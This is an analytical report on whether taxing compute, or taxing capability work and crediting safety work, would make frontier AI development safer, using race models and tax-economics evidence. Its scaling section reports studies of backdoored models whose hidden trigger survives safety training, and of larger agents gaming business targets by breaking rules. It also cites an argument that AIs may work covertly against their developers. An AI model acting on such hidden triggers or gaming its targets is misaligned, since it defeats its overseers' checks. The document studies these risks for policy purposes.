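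With θ = 1.5, each developer initially spends $64 billion and uses one unit of compute for capability work and one for safety effort. The tax reduces these to 0.56 and 0.48 units, so total compute falls by 48 percent and the capability share rises from 50 to 53.6 percent. Although safety effort falls by more than half, the joint chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 64 to about 65.9 percent, because each developer's AI is also about 25 percent less capable and therefore easier to keep safe.

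With θ = 0.5, each developer begins with two units in capability work and one in safety effort. The tax cuts each developer's compute by 52 percent and lowers the capability share from 66.7 to 63.7 percent. The joint chance of avoiding a disaster falls to about 60.6 percent.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint chance of avoiding a disaster, before the tax | 64% | 64% | 64% |
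| The same, with the price doubled | 60.6% | 64% | 65.9% |
| The same, with the price ten times as high | 52.0% | 64% | 70.2% |
| Capability share, before the tax | 66.7% | 60% | 50% |
| Capability share, with the price doubled | 63.7% | 60% | 53.6% |
| Fall in compute, with the price doubled | 52% | 50% | 48% |

The share of compute going to safety falls where the tax helps and rises where it does harm, so a regulator who judged the tax by that share would get both outer cases wrong. This shift in the split also makes the tax's effect smaller, whether it helps or harms. If the developers had halved both uses of compute, the joint chance would have gone to 68.3 percent at θ = 1.5 and to 59.4 percent at θ = 0.5.

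The tax also does little to reduce the risk of disaster, even in the case that favours it. When compute costs ten times its original price, developers buy almost 90 percent less of it, while the chance of a disaster falls only from 36 to 30 percent. A government might accept that if the disaster were large enough, but it would give up most of what the compute could have done, including any benefit to customers, which the model does not count.

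Developers might not object to the tax. At θ = 1.5, doubling the price of compute raises each developer's expected profit from $256 billion to about $262 billion, even after tax, because its rival also cuts back and the prize is slightly more likely to survive. At θ = 0.5, the tax costs each developer about $13 billion in expected profit. Industry support would therefore be some evidence, though weak, that a uniform tax was working as intended, because developers may know more about θ than the government does.

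### How the number of firms changes the answer

In Jensen and colleagues' model of the race, adding developers pushes each of them toward capability work but does not change the threshold for θ. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the number of firms determines how extra resources affect the risk of disaster. Giving each firm more to spend always brings the first artificial general intelligence sooner. It also lowers the risk of disaster when that intelligence arrives, unless the number of firms is above the critical number at which everybody keeps racing at an expected loss, in which case it raises that risk.

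Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains the case with few firms in an article from the university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A firm with more resources can put more into safety alongside its capability work, while firms in a crowded race put speed first.

A compute tax takes resources away, so it has the opposite effects. In a crowded race, it would delay powerful AI and make it safer. With only a few firms, it would still delay powerful AI but make it more dangerous. Even then, the delay might be worthwhile, because enough extra months of safety learning, as in Gan's model, could make up for some loss of safety effort. Neither of the other two models quantifies that tradeoff.

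It is hard to say whether today's industry is above or below the critical number of firms. A regulator can easily count the firms, but the critical number is the one at which the expected payoff from winning turns negative. That depends on how large the firms think the prize is and how likely and how bad they think a disaster would be, and firms have reasons to misstate these beliefs.

Dziuda concludes that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". She suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so they can work on both safety and new capability. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can make the whole race safer by credibly committing to a slower, more careful pace, since its rivals should slow down in response. A public project that put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect. They present these policies as improving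 welfare only in some environments.

A tax might affect the number of firms as well as the resources of each. Jensen and colleagues cannot address this because they do not let developers enter or leave their race. A high enough tax could drive out the weaker firms first. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race less hard when there are fewer of them, so these exits could make the race safer even if the tax reduced safety effort at the firms that stayed. This would be an odd way to design a safety policy, though, and a government that wanted fewer competitors could pursue that more directly.

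### A tax that misses some developers

The analysis so far assumes that every developer pays the same price for compute. A real tax might apply to American companies but not Chinese ones, or to rented compute but not chips that a company owns. Developers who escaped the tax would have a cost advantage over those who paid it.

Jensen and colleagues study such discounts by lowering one developer's price while holding the other's fixed. If θ is not too low, a small discount makes the race more dangerous. Larger discounts eventually reverse this effect, and the joint chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100 percent as the favoured developer's compute becomes free. Its rival can no longer compete in practice, so the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. This result depends on developers caring about capability only because it wins a fixed prize. A developer with other reasons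 to want powerful AI early would keep pushing for capability even without a serious rival.

A tax with gaps is likely to give some developers only a small advantage. In the plain-language summary *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen warns that safety can be especially bad when one developer is only slightly ahead, because those behind may cut corners to catch up.

The effect of a discount on safety also depends on who gets it. When any developer can cause a disaster and θ is high enough, a discount is safer when it goes to the developer who is more productive at capability work, since it widens the lead and reduces pressure on the leader. When θ is low, it is safer when it goes to the laggard. Favouring the more cautious developer, which Jensen and colleagues define as the one that believes safety is more expensive to achieve, can also backfire. It reliably helps only if the rival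 is far less cautious and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the two differ only somewhat, the less cautious developer may respond to the other's discount by taking more risk than the more cautious one can offset.

Jensen concludes in the summary that changing compute prices does not look especially promising for improving safety. Taxes or subsidies that depend on what the developer does, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better. This fits the split formula, in which a price common to both uses has no direct effect, but it assumes somebody can carry out the audit.

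### Does safety get harder as models grow?

Whether a uniform tax raises or lowers safety depends on whether θ exceeds α/β. To keep its safety odds constant as it expands capability work, a developer has to increase its safety compute in proportion to X_p^(θβ/α), and this exponent is above 1 exactly when θ exceeds α/β. A uniform tax therefore helps if the compute needed to keep models safe grows faster than the compute used to make them capable.

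Jensen and colleagues had little to go on. They cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates with size, as a hint that cheaper compute might not be bad for safety. The closest thing to a direct measurement is much more recent. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimates how much compute it takes to bring a given kind of failure below a fixed rate in models of different sizes. In one study Canale reanalysed public data on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as spam, which other researchers had trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs. In another, Canale took the open Qwen2.5 language models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and gave each of them small doses of corrective training until the failure became rare enough. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a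 common measure of its size.)

An exponent of 1 in these results means that the cost of correction grows in step with the size of the model:

| Failure to correct | Estimated exponent | Range after allowing for several tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers fooled by misleading inputs | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
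| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Planted hidden behaviour, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
| Planted hidden behaviour, trigger unknown | no estimate | most runs never reached the target |

Taken at face value, the clearest results suggest that a uniform compute tax would leave developers less safe, because correction becomes relatively cheaper as models grow for false answers, risky dispositions and the classifiers. Canale does not claim this for the most advanced models, and the details give several reasons for caution.

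The exponents are higher among larger models. When Canale drops every Qwen2.5 model smaller than 7 billion parameters, the exponent for false answers rises from −0.05 to 0.63. A curve fitted to all the sizes gives a local exponent near 1 at 72 billion parameters for both false answers and risky dispositions, with wide margins of error. The fixed target is also easier for large models to reach, because they give fewer false answers to begin with. When Canale instead requires each model to halve its own starting error, the exponent for false answers rises from 0.09, measured the same way, to 0.57. Canale also proves that a sum of costs that grow at different rates appears to grow more slowly in small models than it does in large ones, because the fastest-growing cost eventually dominates. One kind of failure with an exponent above 1 would be enough to reverse the sign of the tax's effect on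 safety as a whole.

The planted behaviour is the more troubling case. Canale trained models to give a hostile reply whenever a secret trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 examples were enough at every model size. When it was unknown, the behaviour persisted after 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Canale counted the compute needed to fix a failure but not the compute needed to find it. Checking the results alone took between 45 and 71 percent of the computing time for models of 3 billion parameters or more. If most real safety effort goes into looking for unknown problems, the exponents in the table cover only the part of the work that needs less compute.

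Other recent studies disagree about whether larger models behave worse. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) covers 13 models that researchers had trained to write insecure code, which sometimes makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Larger models deteriorated more, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Models with more than 200 billion parameters account for most of the pattern, and the smallest ones hardly changed. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), models trained repeatedly on their own answers became more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the increase was steadily greater in larger models. In the largest, with 32 billion parameters, harmful compliance rose by 64 and 65 points on two benchmarks. Part of the difference arose because the smaller models were initially more compliant and had less room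 to get worse.

Under pressure to meet a business target, larger models are not consistently safer or less safe than smaller ones. According to *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the larger model in a family sometimes broke rules that the smaller one followed, because it was better at finding ways to game the target. In the Qwen3.6 family, however, the larger model was markedly safer. It foresaw the consequences of the shortcut, refused to take it and reported that it had missed the target. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that scale reduces systematic errors much more than random ones, so the remaining failures in larger models may be rarer but less predictable.

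These studies bear only loosely on θ, because they measure how badly a model behaves after a particular kind of training, not how much compute it would take to correct that behavior. The two need not rise together. In Canale's untrained models, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose with model size from 61 to 96 percent, but the number of examples needed to correct this showed no clear rise.

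Any such measurement also differs from what the model describes. In the equations of Jensen and colleagues, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster rather than the odds of avoiding a bad answer. A flaw that is harmless in a weak model could be catastrophic in a strong one, so θ has to include the rising stakes as well as the rising difficulty. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment improves as models become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If that is right, θ could be well above zero even while every benchmark improves. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that risk also grows because AIs that can reason powerfully without revealing their reasoning are more likely to end up working against their developers without anybody noticing. An experiment that scores visible answers against a fixed target would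 miss most of this.

The split formula links θ to the safety share of research compute, which companies sometimes publish. For two identical developers who lose only the prize in a disaster, a uniform tax makes the race safer if θ is greater than that share divided by twice each developer's own chance of causing a disaster. Anthropic's estimate of the share for one week in July was 6 percent. At that share, if each developer has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, θ must exceed 0.15, which means that doubling capability must lower the safety odds by more than about a tenth. At a 5 percent chance, θ must exceed 0.6 and the odds must fall by more than about a third. At 1 percent, θ must exceed 3 and the odds must fall by more than seven eighths.

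By this rough estimate, people who think the race is very dangerous have good reason to expect a uniform tax to help, while those who think it is fairly safe have reason to expect harm. The estimate treats one company's label for one week as its true safety effort, and it assumes that developers weigh safety against winning as dispassionately as in the model. The thresholds are lower if developers would themselves suffer from a disaster.

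## How much of the harm a tax on a proxy can correct

A compute tax that makes developers safer may still leave most of the harm in place, because two developers can use the same amount of compute, and so pay the same tax, but pose very different risks. A second-best tax is the best one available to a government that cannot tax the harm itself and must tax a proxy, an observable quantity that tends to rise with the harm. Petrol taxes and congestion charges are examples, and economists have measured how much of the first-best gain some of them achieve.

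### The best single rate

The standard rule comes from Diamond's *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (1973), which deals with crowded facilities such as roads. If all users do the same harm, a single charge equal to that harm works perfectly. If their harms differ, the best single rate is an average of the harms, in which each payer counts in proportion to how strongly it responds to the price:

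rate = (h₁r₁ + h₂r₂ + …) / (r₁ + r₂ + …)

Here h is the harm a payer does to others with one more unit, and r is the number of units the payer gives up when the tax rises by one dollar.

Suppose one AI developer does $2 of harm with each unit of compute and uses 3 fewer units for each dollar of tax, while another does $8 of harm with each unit and uses 1 fewer. The best single tax rate is (2×3 + 8×1)/4, or $3.50 per unit. This is below the plain average harm of $5 because three of every four units the tax removes come from the safer developer.

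A tax of t makes a developer cut r×t units. Each unit cut spares other people h in harm and costs the developer an average of t/2 in lost value, so the gain is r×t×(h − t/2). Separate taxes of 2 and 8 would gain 38 in total. A single rate of 3.5 would gain 24.5, or 64 percent of that, and a single rate of 5 would gain 20, or 53 percent.

If the more dangerous developer in this example represents the frontier companies, their tax covers less than half of the harm they do. If they did not respond to price at all, the best rate would be 2, and taxing them would raise revenue without reducing risk. If the two developers' responses to price were swapped, the best rate would be 6.5 and would achieve 86 percent of the first-best gain. A uniform tax therefore works much better if the most dangerous payers are also the most sensitive to price.

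Nobody knows whether frontier developers respond least to a higher price for compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's findings, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, while OpenAI's was growing threefold a year. Companies expanding this fast probably care more about getting chips than about their price, but spending growth doesn't measure how they would react if the price rose.

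Diamond's rule also weights buyers by the number of units they cut, not the percentage. Suppose that a 10 percent price rise leads a frontier developer with 1,000 units to cut its use by 2 percent, and a hundred small developers with 2 units each to cut theirs by 10 percent. The frontier developer and the small developers as a group each give up 20 units, so they get equal weight. If the harm per unit were 8 for the frontier developer and 2 for the small ones, the best rate would be 5. A very large buyer can therefore have a large effect on the rate even if its use falls by only a small percentage when the price rises.

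A shortage of chips could change this result. Epoch AI notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. If factories cannot make more, chips that small developers give up may go to frontier developers. Suppose the safer developer in the first example still gave up three units for each dollar of tax, but the more dangerous one acquired one of them. The formula would then give (2×3 − 8×1)/(3 − 1), or −1, so the best single rate would be a subsidy.

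### Reading the gain from a regression

A government can vary a tax with something it observes, as fuel-economy rules in effect do with a car's rated fuel use. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, found a simple way to measure how well such a tax performs. They consider products that each do a certain harm per unit, and a tax that rises in a straight line with one observed characteristic. Under certain conditions, the best tax is the line that fits the harms most closely. The R² of that fit, the share of the variation in harm that the characteristic accounts for, equals the share of the first-best gain that the tax recovers.

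The result holds because the loss from a wrong tax grows with the square of the error. Doubling the error changes twice as many purchases, and the average loss from each change also doubles. The usual method of fitting a line minimises the sum of squared errors, so it also minimises the loss.

The conditions in the 2018 version of the paper by Jacobsen and colleagues are fairly demanding. Harm per unit must not change when the tax does, and buyers must respond to price at a constant rate. Errors in the tax must be unrelated to how strongly buyers respond, and products with similar errors must not be closer substitutes than other products are. The market must be competitive, and the harm must be its only market failure.

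R² measures the gain over a flat tax that charges every product the average harm, not the gain over having no tax.

Suppose that developers carry out six kinds of training run, using 1 to 6 units of compute. A run here corresponds to a car in fuel-economy rules, so harm per unit means harm per run.

| Compute used by the run | Harm to others | Best tax based on compute | Tax minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
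| 1 | 2 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.7 | +2.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.3 | −1.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.0 | +2.0 |
| 6 | 7 | 5.7 | −1.3 |

The best-fitting line is 1.6 + 0.69 × compute, so the tax is a fee of 1.6 on every run plus 0.69 for each unit of compute. Its squared errors add up to 19.8, compared with 28 under a flat tax of 4, the average harm. R² is 1 − 19.8/28, or 0.29, so the tax recovers 29 percent of the gain from replacing the flat tax with a first-best tax. A compute tax without the fixed fee recovers 19 percent.

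Compared with no tax, the flat tax of 4 achieves 77 percent of the first-best gain, and the tax based on compute achieves 84 percent. The figures of 29 and 84 percent thus describe the same tax, measured from different starting points. The higher figure makes the tax look better than it is, because most of the gain comes from knowing that the average harm is 4, and for AI that average is itself guesswork.

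These percentages assume that all six kinds of run respond equally to price. If the three largest respond a third as strongly as the others, the regression must use Diamond's weights, and the recovered share drops from 29 to 18 percent.

### Evidence from cars and roads

Jacobsen and colleagues applied their method to American fuel-economy rules, which at the time still relied on a laboratory test from 1978. The Environmental Protection Agency had introduced a more realistic test in 2008 for the labels that car buyers see, and had tested a few hundred vehicles both ways. A regression of the new ratings on the old ones gave an R² above 0.97, so a regulator who corrected for the old test's average bias would lose very little by continuing to use it. The estimated recovery is more than 95 percent.

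The same rules also ignore how long a vehicle lasts. Two models with the same rating can have very different lifetime mileage and therefore very different lifetime carbon dioxide emissions. Using data on individual vehicles' mileage at retirement, Jacobsen and colleagues estimated that the rules recover only about a quarter to a third of the gain available from a policy that also considered lifetime. Small random errors in the proxy did little damage compared with omitting a factor that varies greatly between products. Safety effort probably resembles vehicle lifetime more than it resembles test noise.

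Petrol taxes perform about as badly against local air pollution, since a litre of petrol does far more damage in some cars than in others. In *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (2018), Knittel and Sandler find that the best petrol tax corrects less than a third of the loss that this pollution causes. An earlier version, *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation* (2013), compares petrol prices between 1998 and 2008 with emissions and mileage records from California's compulsory smog checks, which covered nearly every car on the state's roads. When the price rose 10 percent, drivers of the quarter of vehicles that emitted the most nitrogen oxides drove 2.9 percent less over two years, while drivers of the cleanest quarter hardly reacted. By Diamond's rule, the best tax was therefore about 50 percent higher than the average damage, but even that rate would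 have removed only about 30 percent of the loss.

Knittel and Sandler also show that if harm follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the best uniform tax recovers a share e^(−σ²) of the first-best gain, where σ² is the variance of that logarithm. Under this formula, a recovery of 30 percent means that a car at the 90th percentile does about 17 times as much damage per mile as one at the 10th. Varying the tax by county would add less than five percentage points, while varying it by type of vehicle, above all by age, would help most.

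Fullerton and West (2010), in *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, reached a much more favourable result. In their simulations, a petrol tax alone achieves 62 percent of the first-best gain, and adding taxes on engine size and vehicle age raises this to 71 percent. They estimated the emissions of 1,261 cars from engine size and age, so cars with the same engine size and age were assigned the same emissions. Knittel and Sandler used each vehicle's own emissions test and found large differences among similar cars.

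A regulator who estimates harm with a formula will therefore tend to overrate the proxies in that formula. This is a danger for AI because training compute is often the first evidence of a model's risk. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the European Union's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as posing systemic risk unless shown otherwise. A regression of official risk ratings on compute could give a high R² simply because officials had used compute to assign the ratings.

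Congestion charges add another source of loss, because drivers can avoid them. Tarduno (2022), in *For Whom the Bridge Tolls*, used drivers' reactions to a 2010 rise in San Francisco Bay Area bridge tolls to simulate charging zones in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York. The best peak-hour charge would achieve 30 to 40 percent of the first-best gain. In San Francisco it would be $2 to $3 a trip, less than the average damage of $3 to $4, because some drivers would move to other roads or hours and cause harm there. A schedule of hourly prices would achieve 60 to 80 percent of the first-best gain.

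When a tax shifts some harm to an untaxed activity or place, the best rate is the harm per unit of the taxed activity minus the harm that reappears elsewhere for each unit the tax removes. Suppose taxed compute does harm of 5 per unit, and 40 percent of the compute a tax drives away moves to a country without the tax, where it does harm of 6 per unit. The best rate is then 5 − 0.4×6, or 2.6. Harm can also leak within a country, from training to inference. *Beyond Training* reviews existing rules with compute thresholds and reports that all of them count training compute and none attaches an obligation to inference. A tax that copied them would miss developers who made a model more capable by letting it run for longer on each problem.

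The petrol and congestion percentages are relative to having no such charge. Relative to the flat-tax baseline, the figure for a uniform petrol tax would be zero, because it is the flat tax.

### Which conditions fail for AI

In the regression result, harm per unit stays fixed when the tax changes. But AI developers can change how dangerous their compute is, and a compute tax changes their incentives to do so. In the earlier example of two racing developers, doubling the price of compute would have cut the chance of disaster from 36 percent to between 17 and 19 percent if harm per unit had stayed fixed. Instead, the chance went to 34 or 39 percent, depending on whether θ > α/β. R² overstates the tax's benefit in both cases because it assumes that harm falls in proportion to compute.

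Unlike car buyers, AI developers compete with one another, so a developer's demand for compute depends on what its rivals do. Any proxy tax charges careful developers too much and careless ones too little, which works like a discount for the careless. Jensen and colleagues found that a small discount for one developer can make a race more dangerous, so errors in the tax may do more harm than their squares suggest. In Gan's model, however, rivals slow down somewhat when one developer does, which would add to the effect of a tax that slowed everybody. R² is therefore likely to understate the gain if the tax falls evenly on developers who pose similar risks, and to overstate it if the tax is often higher on the less dangerous of two close rivals.

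Customers' choices also bias R². Frontier models of similar size are probably closer substitutes for each other than for small models, so a customer who leaves one will usually move to another that is taxed about the same amount. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that R² is too high when products with a similar taxed characteristic are close substitutes. It is too low when products with similar tax errors are close substitutes, which would happen here if customers switched mainly between developers with equally poor safety. Both kinds of substitution exist among cars, where the biases sometimes cancel, but nobody has measured either for AI models.

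The AI industry also lacks the many price-taking firms that the result assumes. Jacobsen and colleagues warn that market power would require modifications, because firms change their markups in response to policy. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. A chip supplier with a large profit margin could absorb part of the tax, so compute would fall by less than the formula predicts. A developer with few competitors may already charge more and serve fewer customers than a competitive firm would. Taxing the compute it uses for those customers would reduce a service that is already too scarce. Market power thus makes the tax less valuable in both the chip market and the market for AI services, and R² does not reflect this loss.

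### Safety effort at a given level of compute

Even if all the conditions held, a compute tax would have a serious weakness, because it wouldn't reward safety work. Suppose that every developer makes the same safety effort and that the harm from each training run equals its compute, so a regression of harm on compute has an R² of 1. Suppose also that any developer could halve the harm by spending 0.2 per unit of compute on better safety work. Under a first-best tax, this work would cut the developer's tax bill by 0.5 per unit, so every developer would do it. Under a compute tax, the bill would stay the same, or rise if the safety work needed compute of its own, so no developer would have a tax reason to do it.

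R² does not measure this loss because it compares developers with one another, whereas each developer can vary its safety effort while its compute stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal tax, which sets a rate for each product, may fall short of first-best when people can reduce harm in ways that a product tax does not affect. For example, they note that a tax on new cars cannot encourage people to scrap old cars at the right time.

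Driving style is a closer parallel to safety effort. Fullerton and West cite tests in which a car emitted almost 20 times as much carbon monoxide when driven aggressively as when driven normally. A petrol tax charges the aggressive driver only for the extra fuel. Fullerton and West had no data on driving style, so their ideal tax ignored it too, and the 62 percent figure leaves out any benefit to others from gentler driving.

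How much this omission matters depends on how much safety effort can achieve. Schmutzler and Goulder (1997), in *The Choice between Emission Taxes and Output Taxes under Imperfect Monitoring*, compare taxes on a polluting firm's output with taxes on its emissions when inspections cost money. A pure output tax can be the best choice only if monitoring is expensive enough and firms have few ways to cut emissions other than producing less.

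AI clearly meets the condition on monitoring, but whether it meets the condition on alternatives is disputed. If advanced models are dangerous almost regardless of what developers do, slower or smaller training is the only remedy, and a compute tax leaves little of the harm uncorrected. But if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in the companion study, the tax leaves much of the harm uncorrected because it does nothing to encourage that research. Faivre and Cen list this as a known limit of corrective taxes, which are ineffective if the state cannot make them depend on all the variables that affect expected harm.

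### Algorithmic progress and the drift of the proxy

Compute predicts capability better than it predicts safety, but still only roughly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute accounted for 32 percent of the variation in their scores on a broad knowledge and reasoning test, and for 45 percent among major developers. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile converted compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If harm per unit of compute varied this much and Knittel and Sandler's lognormal formula applied, the best uniform tax would achieve about 12 percent of the first-best gain over no tax. This figure is only illustrative because test scores do not measure harm.

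The link looks stronger at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. That figure explains how the best models reached their scores, but a regulator can't use it to determine which of three companies with similar compute has the most capable model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) offers some further support for compute as a proxy. A model's raw ability after its initial training often fails to rise with compute, but the best performance that developers can get from it with further training rises consistently. Compute is therefore a reasonable guide to how capable a model could become with further training.

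The relationship also changes from year to year because algorithmic progress, which in practice includes better training data, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews attempts to measure this progress. They include *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) from MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale. *The Price of Progress* (2025) makes a similar estimate for the cost of running finished models.

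| Source | What it covers | Yearly improvement in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Older estimate cited by Epoch AI | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly initial training | 6 times |
| MIRI | All training, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10 times (80 percent range: 2 to 50) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running finished models | About 3 times |

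If harm follows capability, harm per unit of compute rises as fast as capability per unit of compute, and a tax rate that is right today will soon be too low. Epoch AI's best guess implies that the rate would have to rise 100-fold over two years, and the ends of its range imply increases of 4-fold and 2,500-fold. A government that chose 100-fold could therefore set the rate 25 times too high or too low. The calculation assumes that a given capability stays equally dangerous, but better defences might make it less so.

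The training compute of the largest models, which a tax does capture, also grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With efficiency gains of 3 to 10 times a year, compute would account for roughly two fifths to three fifths of the total growth, measured in logarithms. In some years it accounts for less. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model, according to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Under a tax on training compute, OpenAI would have owed less for the newer model.

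Falling compute needs also reduce what a government can tax. Barnett cites estimates that these needs fall by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and warns that any compute threshold would have to keep coming down, until developers could train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. If a single consumer chip were enough, regulation through compute would probably become infeasible.

If efficiency rose equally for everybody, a government could raise the rate each year without changing the structure of the tax. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that it does. The paper compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a more demanding one. Most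 of the other innovations tested gave small gains that did not depend on scale. If this pattern holds, harm per unit of compute rises faster for large training runs than for small ones, and the tax would need to become steeper as well as higher. But the evidence comes from small models, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions about larger ones require an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

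Scale-dependent progress would make a compute tax more effective in the short run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that scale-dependent improvements in algorithms do not deliver large advances until developers have the compute to exploit them, so a tax that held back compute would also hold back some of the benefit of new algorithms. But the paper also suggests that developers facing a long-term shortage of compute might learn to make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A tax could have the same effect as a shortage. A developer that found a way to train the same model with half the compute would halve its tax bill without making the model any safer.

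## Taxing capability work and crediting safety work

A uniform compute tax gives developers no reason to prefer safety effort to capability work. A government could instead tax only the compute used for capability work, and perhaps subsidise the compute used for safety effort. Developers would then pay less for safety effort, but also for any other work they could pass off as safety.

### Two prices for compute

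In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, a single price for compute drops out of the formula for the split. If capability compute costs r_p a unit and safety compute costs r_s, the prices stay in it:

X_p/X_s = (r_s/r_p)·(β/α)[(1 + s)·q(1 − q)/(q + d) − θ]

Doubling r_p alone halves the ratio of capability compute to safety compute, apart from a smaller adjustment as the safety odds, s, change.

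In the earlier example, two developers, each 80 percent safe, race for a $1 trillion prize with compute at $32 billion a unit. Suppose a tax of the same amount per unit now falls only on capability compute. If θ = 1.5, the joint chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 64 to 69.6 percent, compared with 65.9 percent under the uniform tax. If θ = 0.5, it rises to 67.2 percent, whereas the uniform tax lowered it to 60.6 percent. The targeted tax therefore improves safety on both sides of the threshold that determined whether a uniform tax helped or harmed. At θ = 1.5, it also improves safety almost as much as a uniform tax that makes all compute ten times as expensive, while reducing total compute by 21 percent instead of almost 90 percent.

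Safety effort doesn't increase, however. At θ = 1.5, each developer cuts its capability compute from 1 unit to 0.68 and its safety compute from 1 unit to 0.90, so safety's share of compute rises. Safety compute falls because less capable models are easier to keep safe, so another unit of safety work achieves less.

A government could encourage safety effort by offering a credit for half the cost of safety compute and leaving capability compute untaxed. At θ = 1.5, the credit raises safety compute to 1.87 units and the joint chance of avoiding a disaster to 67.7 percent. Capability compute also rises, to 1.24 units, because developers have more reason to pursue the prize when a disaster is less likely. At θ = 0.5, the joint chance of avoiding a disaster is 70.2 percent with the credit, higher than with the tax.

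The tax and the credit both make capability compute twice as expensive as safety compute. They differ only in the general level of prices, which is half as high under the credit, so the choice depends on the same condition as before: the tax is safer if θ is above α/β, and the credit is safer if it is below. Jensen and colleagues mention work by Han and others on a different model, in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development both reduce risk under certain conditions, but only the taxes can go too far and hold back useful innovation. The credit costs the government about $30 billion per developer at θ = 1.5, while the tax raises about $22 billion.

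### Relabelling

These results assume that developers report their compute honestly. A developer could instead relabel capability work as safety work to pay less tax or earn a credit. If it relabels a fraction m of its capability compute, it pays tax on only the remaining 1 − m, so a tax of t per unit works like a tax of (1 − m)t. When relabelling is free, m goes to 1, and the tax raises no revenue and does not change what developers do. Developers cannot avoid a uniform tax by relabelling, because it applies the same rate to capability and safety compute.

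The table continues the example. Each figure is the joint chance that the two developers avoid a disaster.

| Policy | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax or credit | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Uniform tax that doubles the price of compute | 60.6% | 64% | 65.9% |
| Same tax on capability compute only | 67.2% | 69.2% | 69.6% |
| Same tax on capability compute, half of it relabelled | 65.9% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
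| Credit for half the cost of safety compute | 70.2% | 69.2% | 67.7% |
| Same credit, with all compute declared as safety | 67.2% | 64% | 62.2% |

At θ = 1.5, developers would have to relabel about three quarters of their capability compute as safety compute before the targeted tax did worse than a uniform tax at the same rate. At θ of 1 or below, the uniform tax doesn't improve safety, so the targeted tax is at least as good even with heavy relabeling.

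Misreporting does more harm under a credit than under a tax, because a developer that declares all its compute as safety work is subsidized for all of it. At θ = 1.5, this leaves everyone less safe than if the government had done nothing, and it raises the government's cost from about $30 billion to $61 billion per developer. Combining the tax with the credit would further increase the incentive to relabel compute, since each relabelled unit would avoid a $32 billion tax and earn a $16 billion credit.

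The cost of relabelling limits its use. Suppose that disguising a unit of capability compute costs $16 billion, counting the doctored records, the token safety staff and the chance of a penalty. A developer will pay any tax below that amount but disguise everything if the tax is higher, so raising the rate further has no effect. A tax of $32 billion per unit would collect nothing, but the cost of the disguise would still make capability work more expensive, by half as much as the tax was meant to. The result for safety is the same as in the half-relabelled row of the table.

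A government therefore has to choose between a tax that steers developers toward safety and a uniform tax that penalises safety effort too. The first is limited by how much it costs developers to relabel capability work as safety work, while the government can set the second as high as it likes. If θ might be below α/β, the uniform tax is hard to defend. If θ is clearly above α/β and relabelling costs almost nothing, only the uniform tax works.

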